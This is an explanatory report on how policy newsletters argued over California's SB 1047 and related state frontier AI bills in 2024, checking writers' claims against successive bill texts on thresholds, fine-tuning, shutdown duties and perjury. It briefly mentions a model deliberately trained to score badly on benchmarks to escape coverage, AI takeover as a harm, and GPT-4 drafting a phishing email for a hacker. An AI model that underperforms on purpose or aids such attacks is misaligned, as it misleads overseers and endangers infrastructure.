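# Policy newsletters and the fight over US state frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

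## The bills and the newsletters that argued over them

A state frontier AI bill is a proposed state law that imposes duties on developers of the largest and most capable AI models to prevent large-scale harm. The best-known example is California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or very large economic damage, and be able to shut it down. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

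While SB 1047 moved through the legislature, a small group of writers read its successive drafts and published their interpretations, mostly in email newsletters. They disagreed sharply about the bill, and later about other frontier bills in California and New York, state bills on discrimination by automated systems, and federal proposals to override state AI law altogether.

### Why states acted while Congress did not

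Congress held numerous hearings on AI regulation in 2023. By the summer of 2024 it had mostly given up on acting until after the November elections, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The main federal measure was President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which a later president could rescind. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, argued for the bill on the grounds that most companies already did safety testing to comply with the order and that a statute would outlast it.

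States were also already regulating technology. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, counts more than a dozen that had passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018. Utah had begun requiring generative AI systems to disclose that they are not human, and Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment of protected groups resulting from the use of an automated system. California's legislature alone was considering 31 AI bills in May 2024, according to The Dispatch's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024). In *California's Effort to Regulate AI Would Stifle Innovation*, the investor Lauren Wagner, who opposed SB 1047, put the national total at 745 for the first half of the year, ten times the figure for all of 2023.

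Unlike most of these bills, SB 1047 attached duties to the making of a model, whatever anyone later did with it. Colorado's law is use-based, so a lender or an employer takes on duties when it lets software help with a consequential decision. Much of the argument in the newsletters was about whether it made sense to regulate the making of models. There was a separate dispute over whether a state should be the one to do it. OpenAI held that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for Congress. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, said he would welcome a strong federal law that displaced his own.

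### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it in advance, while nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure taken from Biden's order. By June 2024 the text also required that the computing power cost more than $100 million. A model had to exceed both thresholds to be a "covered model", the bill's term for a model to which its duties applied. Because compute gets cheaper, a threshold based on operations alone would have reached smaller and smaller companies over time, and the dollar threshold prevented this.

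Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, often to specialise it. It usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. A law aimed at developers has to say whether the company that built the model or the one that altered it is responsible for the altered version. In June 2024 the bill set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. Below that, the result was a derivative model still covered by the original developer's duties. At or above it, whoever did the fine-tuning became a developer with duties of their own. The final text added a minimum cost of $10 million.

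An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. (The newsletters usually say "open source", which strictly means something wider.) Once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw the model or block a user, as a company that offers its model only through its own servers can, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. Any rule that holds developers responsible for modified versions of their models therefore weighs more heavily on those who publish their weights, which is why open models came up in nearly every criticism of SB 1047.

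### How the bill moved through Sacramento

California's legislature has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. The legislator who introduces a bill is called its author and stays in charge of its wording. Outside groups that propose or back a bill are called its sponsors. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit.

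The bill then goes to the committees that deal with its subject and, if it costs money, to an Appropriations Committee, which can hold it in a "suspense file" before deciding. Staff write a public analysis before each hearing. If the committees approve the bill, it goes to a floor vote and then repeats the process in the other house. If the second house changes the bill, the first house must vote on the changes. Most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly.

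The text can change at almost any of these stages. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy, on its page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists twelve versions of SB 1047, ten of them amended. Four of the ten came from Wiener's amendments between hearings, five followed committee votes, and the last came on the Assembly floor.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
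|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee, with major amendments (in print 19 August) | 11–3 |
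| 22 August | Further amendments on the Assembly floor | |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurs in the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the August text was milder. This suggests that senators were responding to the campaign around the bill at least as much as to its wording.

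California's governor normally has 12 days to sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. For the hundreds of bills that arrive at the end of a session, the limit is 30 days, so the decision on SB 1047 came at the end of September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. For SB 1047 that meant 27 votes in the Senate, where more than 27 members had voted for the bill, and 54 in the Assembly, where 48 had. The last entry in the official record shows the veto awaiting consideration in the Senate.

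### The critics

Dean Ball published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* on his newsletter Hyperdimensional in the week Wiener introduced the bill. At the time he managed a programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He told readers that he was not writing on Hoover's behalf, that he was not a lawyer, and that his argument assumed open-source AI to be a net good. During 2024 he moved to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He was among the critics who read the bill most closely and wrote about it most often. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called Ball's newsletter "popular" when introducing it on the Lawfare podcast, but gave no readership figure.

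Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason and the faculty director of Mercatus, writes the long-running blog Marginal Revolution. His main role in the debate was to bring Ball's analysis to a much broader readership. In April 2024 he published an email from Ball as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*.

Brian Chau, a former machine-learning engineer, wrote the newsletter From the New World and ran Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit whose *About Us* page gives its purpose as opposing "the escalating panic around AI". Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and resist regulating it. After the Senate vote, Chau published *Block SB 1047*, which argues against the bill in a sentence, then a paragraph, then an essay, and ends with a reading list. *Alliance for the Future director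 Brian Chau*, a hostile investigation in the rival newsletter Transformer, accused his campaign of making several false claims, including that the bill would create a state office with police powers.

Chau's reading list linked to a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, wrote against state AI bills in general and, according to Transformer, had endorsed Chau.

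Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning laboratory Google Brain, had the strongest technical credentials of the group. He writes the opening letter of The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. His objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs* was one of principle and hardly depended on the bill's specific provisions. He argued that safety is a property of applications, and that you cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He credited the point to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. His letter after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, opens with "We won!"

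### The defenders, and those in between

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a free newsletter with a long AI update every week and usually four other posts. He considers catastrophic and existential risk from AI a serious prospect, and he defended SB 1047 at greater length than anyone else. On his subscription page, he calls himself a journalist, describes paid subscriptions as voluntary support, and offers consulting, including commissioned posts, at $1,000 an hour. He also warns there that he publishes fast and cannot fully check everything.

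Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote openly as a supporter of SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, published after the veto, he disclosed that a former girlfriend had explained AI risk to Wiener before the bill existed, and that the rest of his account came from anonymous sources among the bill's supporters.

Organisations on that side ran their own newsletters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, claimed more than 43,000 subscribers for its monthly newsletter in the issue *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*. Comparable figures for the individual writers are hard to find.

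Some people fitted neither camp. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, covered the subject as a reporter. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, had at first leaned towards supporting the bill. He brought Ball together with Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the software engineer Steve Newman for *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Labenz thought the amended version was less ambitious and probably better.

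This middle ground was uncomfortable. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on Lawfare after the veto that SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. But Ball did not disagree with Mowshowitz on everything. In a passage Alexander quotes, Ball called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules.

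### What makes a reading accurate

SB 1047 went through twelve versions in seven months, so whether a claim about it was correct could depend on the month. Ball wrote in February that the bill would reach startups as well as large companies, because its definition of a covered model included any model that performed as well as one above the compute threshold. He quoted the clause, which was in the bill as introduced. By 18 June, the clause was no longer in the definition given in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so the same claim would have been false in July.

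A writer's reading of a bill should therefore be judged against the version in print on the day the writer published. A later amendment doesn't make an accurate criticism wrong, though it may be a sign that somebody listened. In August, the Appropriations Committee voted four days before the amended text appeared, so anyone who wrote in between had only summaries and should be judged less strictly.

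The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, summarized the bill as a duty to notify the government and submit a safety plan, whistleblower protection, and liability for companies that fail to take reasonable precautions before a catastrophe. "Unless I'm badly mistaken," he wrote, those were the main things in it. He left out outside audits, the shutdown capability, and the rule that operators of large computing clusters identify their customers, all of which were in both the June text and the final one.

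An official or scholarly source does not settle a dispute by its standing alone either. The Assembly committee's analysis is reliable on what the clauses said, but it calls the requirements "not onerous", which is an opinion. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the leading computing journal Communications of the ACM, presents the compute and cost thresholds as alternatives, when a model had to pass both. Alexander's totals for the final votes, 49–15 and 29–9, differ slightly from the official 48–16 and 30–9.

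Much of what the newsletters claimed went beyond the bill's wording. Some claims concerned how a judge would apply a flexible phrase such as "reasonable assurance", and others were predictions, like Chau's warning that the bill would devastate California's lead in AI research. Case law on similar phrases can make one legal reading more plausible than another. But because of the veto, no court interpreted SB 1047 and no company had to comply with it, so the predictions about its effects were never directly tested.

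## The first reading of SB 1047, February to April 2024

Ball published "California's Effort to Strangle AI" in Hyperdimensional when SB 1047 was still in the form Wiener had introduced. He quoted the bill at length alongside his commentary, so readers can easily check his interpretation. He concluded that the bill would apply the precautionary principle (that developers must show a new technology is safe before proceeding) to all AI development, and would in effect outlaw new open-source models. Mowshowitz replied the same month in Don't Worry About the Vase. After going through the bill section by section and then Ball's post, he thought that he or Ball, or both, must have badly misunderstood the bill.

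As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a positive safety determination. To do so, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. If it could, it sent a certificate to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model, but first had to secure it against theft, build in a means of shutting it down and write a safety and security protocol. It also had to test the model after training.

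### Which models the bill reached

Ball based his claim that the bill would reach startups on its clause about models that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the usual benchmarks. He pointed to how quickly small models were catching up. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had hundreds of billions of parameters. By early 2024, he wrote, a new open model with a small fraction of that number was matching or beating it almost every week. Frontier performance would presumably keep getting cheaper to achieve in the same way.

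Lawyers at DLA Piper read the definition as Ball did. Their *California's SB-1047* (2024), a client alert dated 20 February, explained that a model could qualify through compute, performance, or both. They called the compute threshold extremely high, since no existing model had used that much computing power.

Mowshowitz thought Ball had greatly overstated the significance of the clause. He read it as covering only models as good as the best available, which then meant GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude. No open-weight model came near them. Meta and the French developer Mistral might have to worry next, but he didn't consider either a small startup.

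If the point of comparison stayed at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, cheaper models would come under the bill each year, as Ball feared. If it moved with the frontier, only a few companies would ever have to comply. The introduced wording allowed both readings, because "in 2024" could have described either the year of training or the level of performance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the first hearing on 2 April, supports Ball's reading. By then the clause compared a model's performance with that of one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Staff explained that its purpose was to keep dangerous models covered as training became more efficient. They added that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity", since nobody had settled who would choose the benchmarks. Ball was wrong about the timing, however.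 He wrote that the bill "applies to startups", but in February no startup had a model that would have qualified.

He also left out a clause that would have softened the effect. A developer could make the safety determination if its model scored lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one, or than an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Mowshowitz relied heavily on this clause, arguing that any model behind the frontier would qualify automatically, and that a frontier model would too once a competitor released something substantially better. But the competitor's model would have needed its own safety determination, so a follower could not use the leading model to qualify if the leader could not make one. Mowshowitz also worried that the clause was too generous, because a developer could qualify by deliberately training a model to do badly on the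 benchmarks.

The definition had one more paragraph, on models "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but "of otherwise similar general capability". Ball called it baffling. The bill defined no benchmark threshold, and he asked what the capability was supposed to be similar to. He suspected sloppy drafting but thought the paragraph might cover every general-purpose language model. Mowshowitz found it perfectly clear. He read it as ensuring that a model as capable as the leaders would be covered even if it did badly on a single test.

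Mowshowitz's account of the purpose is more natural, because "similar" has to refer back to the models in the previous paragraph, and an ordinary chatbot wasn't similar to those. But Ball was right that the threshold had no definition, and another section required courts to construe the whole act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which gave developers reason to worry about a vague clause. By the April hearing, staff were describing a definition with only the compute and performance tests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, kept the idea of general capability only in the rules for claiming an exemption.

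### What a developer had to do before training

Ball's main structural claim was that the bill imposed its precautions before training, when nobody could know what the model would be able to do. He wrote that developers can forecast benchmark scores fairly well, but that models often show particular abilities no one predicted. Mowshowitz denied that the bill required this. In his view, a developer that could not show in advance that a model was safe would train it and certify it afterwards, so the early determination was an escape clause and an odd thing to object to.

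Mowshowitz missed the last item on the list of duties that applied before training began. Besides securing the model, preparing for a shutdown and writing the protocol, the developer had to refrain from training altogether if "an unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use the model to cause a critical harm. Ball had quoted this item in full.

Ball's description of the longer route also has faults. He presented it as a regulatory process lasting months or perhaps years. Preparing a protocol might well have taken months, but the developer would have written it, put it into effect and sent a copy to the Frontier Model Division, which would have had no power to approve or reject it. He also placed the developer's chance to certify before training, although the bill provided a second chance once the developer had trained and tested the model. His list of conditions for releasing an uncertified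 model began with "Prevent an individual from being able to use the hazardous capabilities". This left out the clause's opening instruction to "implement reasonable safeguards and requirements" to that end, which made a duty to take reasonable measures look like a duty to prevent such use altogether.

Before the April hearing, an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a much worse mistake. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would stop all frontier training, because developers could not train a model without a safety determination and could not make the determination without training. Committee staff answered that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could make the safety determination, and they expected most developers would be unable to make it before training.

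Mowshowitz agreed with Ball on that point, writing that if a model is worth training, probably nobody can know beforehand whether it is safe. Developers would therefore usually have taken the longer route for any model that advanced the frontier. Whether that route's duties amounted to the precautionary principle depends on how strictly one uses the term. They applied to developers before any harm had occurred, but they allowed training unless the remaining risk was unreasonable.

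On the longer route the developer had to "implement all covered guidance". This included publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and of the Frontier Model Division. It also included industry best practices, such as safety standards that experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognised, and the applicable standards of standard-setting organisations. Ball pointed out that developers would have to follow all of it, and asked sarcastically whether the sources would never contradict each other. Mowshowitz thought no court would apply the clause so literally. He argued that a practice that broke the law couldn't be a best practice, and that California would decide which outside standards were applicable.

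Ball's reading fits the wording better. The definition covered "any of the following", so each item on the list counted as covered guidance, and developers had to implement all of it. No clause in the bill as introduced gave the state the job of deciding which standards applied. A judge would probably have excused a developer caught between two contradictory rules, as Mowshowitz assumed, but the developer would have had to train its model before finding out. The committee's staff conceded in April that the language was "arguably overly vague" and reported that Wiener had left the definition open on purpose because the field was still changing. The 16 April version removed the standard-setting organisations and the experts from the list.

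Ball's last complaint about the Frontier Model Division was that it could charge developers for its running costs. Qualified staff are expensive, he wrote, and the fees might become an implicit tax on AI. He did not mention that the bill limited fees to the "reasonable costs of administering this section", which covered only the Division. The Division therefore could not have charged developers to build CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in a different section. His concern still applied under this limit, because the Division would have had to write standards, accredit auditors, review certificates, publish incident reports and run two advisory committees, and a handful of companies would have shared the cost. Neither he nor anyone else had an estimate of the amount. Mowshowitz did not discuss the fees.

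### The phishing email

To show how hard it would be to rule out a hazardous capability, Ball described a hacker who wants to break into a wastewater treatment plant. The hacker tells GPT-4, in broken English, that he is the plant's IT director and needs all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link, forges the director's address and sends it. Ball tried the request and GPT-4 complied. He asked how a developer could be sure that every piece of critical infrastructure was safe against emails like this one.

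The relevant part of the definition covered models that could enable "at least five hundred million dollars" of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if that damage would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The bill defined critical infrastructure partly by how its loss would affect public health or safety. An urban wastewater plant would very likely qualify, but the example meets no other part of the definition.

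The hacker in Ball's example obtains some passwords. To reach the $500 million threshold, he would have to use them to cause that much damage, either at one plant or across many in a linked campaign, since the clause added together "multiple related incidents". Ball did not describe any such damage, though he had quoted the $500 million figure a few paragraphs earlier and asked whether $50 million of damage by an AI model acting on its own wouldn't also be worrying.

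The requirement about difficulty is a bigger problem for Ball, because his own example does not meet it. The hacker supplied the link and the forged address, and the model supplied good English, which a fluent acquaintance or a weaker model could also have done. The comparison was with an attacker who had no covered model, so every smaller model on the market counted as an alternative, including the open ones that Ball said were catching up fast. GPT-4 itself may not have been a covered model, as Ball wrote that the compute threshold "might not even apply" to it.

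There is a stronger argument behind the example. The bill regulated models by their capabilities, and a developer had to consider versions with the safeguards removed and new tools attached. Suppose a future model could find weaknesses in a network and carry out most of an intrusion by itself. The damage would still depend on how well the victims had protected their systems, which the developer cannot inspect, and the developer would have to judge all this before training. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, also recognized this difficulty. It told the committee that the $500 million threshold was very high and extremely hard to assess in early testing, and it wanted the threshold removed so that any capability for such attacks would require precautions. If the legislature had agreed, Ball's plant would have been a much better example, though he would still have had to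 show that the attack would be significantly harder without the model.

Mowshowitz answered in general terms and did not work through the email. He wrote that critics like Ball imagine a developer must show its product could never do harm, when the bill was concerned with mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions. A subsection of the bill that Ball did not discuss partly supports Mowshowitz. It made a safety determination unreasonable if the developer had ignored "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and it counted a risk as foreseeable once a comparable developer or the federal AI Safety Institute, among others, had identified it. That gave developers something definite to check, although the wording did not prevent a court from finding other risks foreseeable.

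Ball repeated the example in a shorter form in his April email to Cowen, which Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He asked whether using GPT-4 to write a phishing email against a wastewater plant would "count", and answered "quite possibly so". In February he had used the example to ask what a developer could be sure of, but now the phishing email itself seemed to be the offence. Readers of the blog would not have learned that the bill required damage of $500 million or that the model had to make a significant difference. Ball also wrote that the bill referred to models causing "tens of millions in damage" by breaking the law autonomously. The figure was $500 million in both the introduced text, which he had quoted correctly in February, and the 16 April version.

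The email also described the bill's "basic mechanism" as a requirement to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. Developers never had to give that assurance, because they could accept a longer list of duties instead of certifying a safety determination. The California Legislature's April text made this clearer by renaming the determination a "limited duty exemption" and saying that a developer "may" decide whether it qualified. Ball was partly right about perjury, since by then developers who took the longer route also had to sign an annual certificate under penalty of perjury, but that certificate covered whether they had complied with their duties. He also argued that shutdown duties threatened open models, a point that was debated in the following months.

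### Could an honest mistake be a felony?

The claim about criminal law in Ball's February post matters more than anything he wrote about benchmarks. He claimed that a developer "who is wrong about their model's safety would be guilty of a felony", whether or not they had any part in the harm. He based this on the bill's requirement that developers certify a safety determination under penalty of perjury.

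Under California's *Penal Code section 118*, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, a material matter "which he or she knows to be false". The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the standard jury instruction, states that a defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. The instruction cites authority for this going back to an 1898 decision, which the California Supreme Court approved in 1998.

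If an executive signs a certificate after careful testing and the model later helps someone cause a disaster, the executive was wrong but did not commit perjury. Signing after seeing test results that point to a hazardous capability is perjury, even if no harm ever follows. Ball was right that the offence is a felony, for which the California Code sets a prison term of two, three or four years. But he was wrong about who would be guilty of it. His opening caveat that he was not a lawyer doesn't excuse the error, because he stated the claim as a plain consequence of the bill.

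Neither Ball nor Wiener mentioned that California law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An executive who flatly certified that a model was safe, without having looked at any evidence, could therefore be at risk. The jury instruction includes this rule as an optional passage alongside the defence of honest belief, and it is uncertain how the two would have applied to a forecast about an untrained model. The bill reduced the risk by requiring the certificate to give the basis for the developer's conclusion, since a signatory who sets out the tests and the reasoning has hardly made an unqualified statement.

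Under the introduced bill, a developer that was honest but careless mainly risked civil penalties. An unreasonable determination did not relieve it of the other duties, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or 30 percent for a later violation. By 20 March an amendment protected good-faith errors, provided that the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Errors discovered after those 30 days were not protected. Mowshowitz, who worried that the penalties were too weak, did not respond to the felony claim, although it was the clearest error in the post.

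### How the claim grew into talk of jail

The idea reappeared in several forms over the following months. In his April email, Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they'd had to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes, with "potential jail time on the line". In an article for the Orange County Register, he returned to the wastewater plant and wrote that developers in that situation "might be investigated for perjury", which he compared to prosecuting Ford over a bank robber's Mustang. Saying that developers might be investigated is a weaker claim than saying they would be guilty, but the example still contained no false statement to investigate. The industry group Chamber of Progress reproduced the passage on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, and added that perjury carries up to four years in prison.

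In June the startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from about 140 AI startups. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, the signatories warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This repeats Ball's February error more bluntly, though there is no evidence that the letter's drafters took it from him. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was more careful, writing on its podcast page that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division could mean jail for perjury, which was correct if "misrepresenting" means lying.

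Wiener at first overstated the case in the other direction, telling Politico's California Playbook that the bill was not going "to send anyone to prison" (*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 21 June 2024). It could have done so if someone had lied on a certificate. He was more exact in a public letter to both firms on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are harms that a model causes or wrong predictions about its performance. He compared the certificate to a tax return or a driving licence application, where the crime is an intentional lie. A few days later he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

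The dispute about jail lasted until the legislature removed the perjury provisions in August. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) could then state that the bill contained no criminal violations.

### Verdicts on the first reading

Several of Ball's February criticisms hold up well, and the April email is less accurate than the post it condensed.

| Provision or claim | Ball | Mowshowitz, February |
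|---|---|---|
| "Similar performance" | Accurate on the wording, premature about startups | Accurate about 2024 models, mistaken that all models behind the frontier were exempt |
| "Similar general capability" | Accurate that the bill left terms undefined, arguable that it could cover every general-purpose model | Arguable |
| Safety determination before training | Arguable: duties did begin before training, but no regulator had to approve | Mistaken: he overlooked the bar on training with unreasonable risk |
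| All covered guidance | Accurate | Arguable |
| Fees | Arguable: he left out the cap, but nobody knew the costs | No reply |
| Hazardous capabilities hard to rule out in advance | Accurate | Accurate: he agreed, and noted the scale of harm required |
| The phishing email | Mistaken | No specific reply |
| "Tens of millions in damage" (April) | Mistaken | |
| Developers must guarantee safety (April) | Mistaken | |
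| An honest error is a felony | Mistaken | No reply |

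## The guides defending SB 1047, May to July 2024

For almost three months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, few people argued about it in public. The San Francisco Chronicle and the Washington Post ran articles, and Ball and Mowshowitz had their exchange. At the end of April, objections suddenly spread across Twitter and Substack. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that some were helpful, some came from careless reading, and some were alarmist. In his own newsletter, he traced the uproar to a claim that the legislature was fast-tracking the bill, and he called that claim disputed and seemingly incorrect.

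The official history supports him. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the Senate sent the bill to two policy committees on 14 February, and on 5 March the first of them gave four weeks' notice of its hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 38-page analysis lists the bill as non-urgent, so it lacked the status that lets a California law take effect at once. But both committees had approved it unanimously by 23 April, and anyone who first heard of it that week could easily have thought it was moving fast. Ball's email on Marginal Revolution had just reached a much larger readership than his February post, and Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI published a critique on 29 April, though nobody has shown which post mattered most.

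### How the guides worked, and what they conceded

Mowshowitz answered on 2 May with a very long question-and-answer post, and the magazine Asterisk published his condensed version that month. Scott Alexander summarised the case on Astral Codex Ten, in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, covered the same material. Its writer estimated spending about four hours reading the bill, writing and editing.

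Each guide's writer imagines a company about to train a model and works through the bill, asking at each step what the company would have to do. A company has no obligations if it is below the thresholds or is modifying somebody else's model. One that is behind the frontier can claim an exemption, and the rest must write a protocol, secure the model, test it and report. Mowshowitz then listed misconceptions, admitted problems, and proposed replacement wording by section number. By August, his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) offered a short version for most readers and a long one based on a complete reading of the bill. The Forum writer drew a flowchart and added an appendix on what would make them oppose the bill.

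The method makes a guide easy to check, but it covers only the company that has duties under the bill. A reader who builds on that company's model learns little about whether there will be another. The guides also weren't independent. Alexander was summarising Mowshowitz, and the Forum writer referred readers to Mowshowitz on the bill's main loophole, so the guides' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

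All three supported the bill but wanted it changed. Mowshowitz named two flaws. First, the definition of a derivative model set no limit on how much further training someone else could do. Second, the test for a hazardous capability asked whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause "without access to a covered model". Once such models made every kind of work easier, they would make crime easier too. In the longer post, he gave the example of a model that handled payroll for a group building a nuclear weapon. He wanted the test to compare a model with covered models already known to be safe.

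Alexander noticed a clause that Mowshowitz had overlooked in February, which barred a developer from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. He thought the clause needed clarifying. He also admitted that the bill could be excellent or terrible, depending on who interpreted it.

The Forum writer thought the harm threshold was probably too low and that regulation should mostly concern events such as the deaths of more than 100 million people or an AI takeover. One suggested replacement was whether a model could let a small, moderately competent team kill over a million people. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank that opposed the bill, questioned the $500 million figure because damage is hard to measure. It cited a simple attack that a 15-year-old used to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million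 to $1.2 billion, depending on whether they include lost business. The point about measurement is fair, but the attack would not have met the bill's test because the boy didn't use an AI model.

### Shutting down copies

The bill required a developer without an exemption to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. In May the definition covered the model's copies and derivatives on any computer or storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The Foundation quoted this and concluded that a developer could comply only by keeping its model closed, since nobody can recall published weights. Mowshowitz argued that the drafters would have had no reason to mention custody if they had meant every copy in existence, so a developer whose weights other people had downloaded was "off the hook".

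The difficulty is the phrase "a person". The bill's definition, as the Assembly privacy committee's analysis reproduces it, starts with "an individual" and goes on to firms and other nongovernmental organisations. Read literally, the clause could therefore have meant copies in anybody's possession. Alexander conceded in a footnote that the wording was "a little ambiguous", but wrote incorrectly that the bill defined a person as a corporation.

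The narrow reading is still much better. If "a person" meant anyone at all, the words about custody would exclude little except government computers, which would be a strange aim for the drafters. The clause also mentioned computers "remotely provided by agreement", which makes sense if the drafters were thinking of a developer renting servers. Wiener's office told Asterisk that it intended the narrow meaning. The Foundation's reading had some basis in the grammar, but the Foundation introduced its conclusion with "Of course" and did not discuss the limiting words it had just quoted.

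By 5 June the shutdown duty covered only copies in the custody of the original developer or of "a person that operates a computing cluster". Including cluster operators created a new problem, because a developer does not control other companies' clusters. An exclusion for models obtained under a standard licence, without negotiation, removed most such cases. The California Chamber of Commerce complained, correctly, that the exclusion was hard to interpret. After the hearing on 18 June, the duty covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. Committee staff assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

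Mowshowitz wasn't pleased with the exemption he had found. He wrote that it gave open models special treatment "in a way that seems damaging to the core needs of the bill", because copies outside a developer's control would be the hardest to stop.

The clause gave companies little reason to avoid open models, though cautious ones might have done so anyway. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, argued later in the year that developers would be unwilling to build on a model that somebody might switch off, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. By then the bill did not require the original developer to disable downloaded copies. Customers using a model through its developer's servers could lose access, but that is already true of any online service. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, but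 only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the order would have been against whoever had violated the act.

### Responsibility for other people's fine-tunes

The critics had a much stronger case on derivative models. In May the bill defined a derivative model as any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model, or a combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. Before releasing a non-exempt model, a developer had to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. When testing the model, the developer also had to consider what outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning. The original developer was therefore responsible, within reasonable limits, for other people's versions.

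The guides accepted this. Mowshowitz gave the example of Meta publishing a large Llama model and another company continuing to train it with 10^27 operations, ten times the bill's threshold. The result would still have been a derivative, so Meta would have been responsible for it. Alexander thought one would have to trust a judge to say "no, that's stupid". Mowshowitz proposed making the new company responsible once it had used 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The bill included a 25 percent limit by 5 June, and the Assembly committee replaced it with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations.

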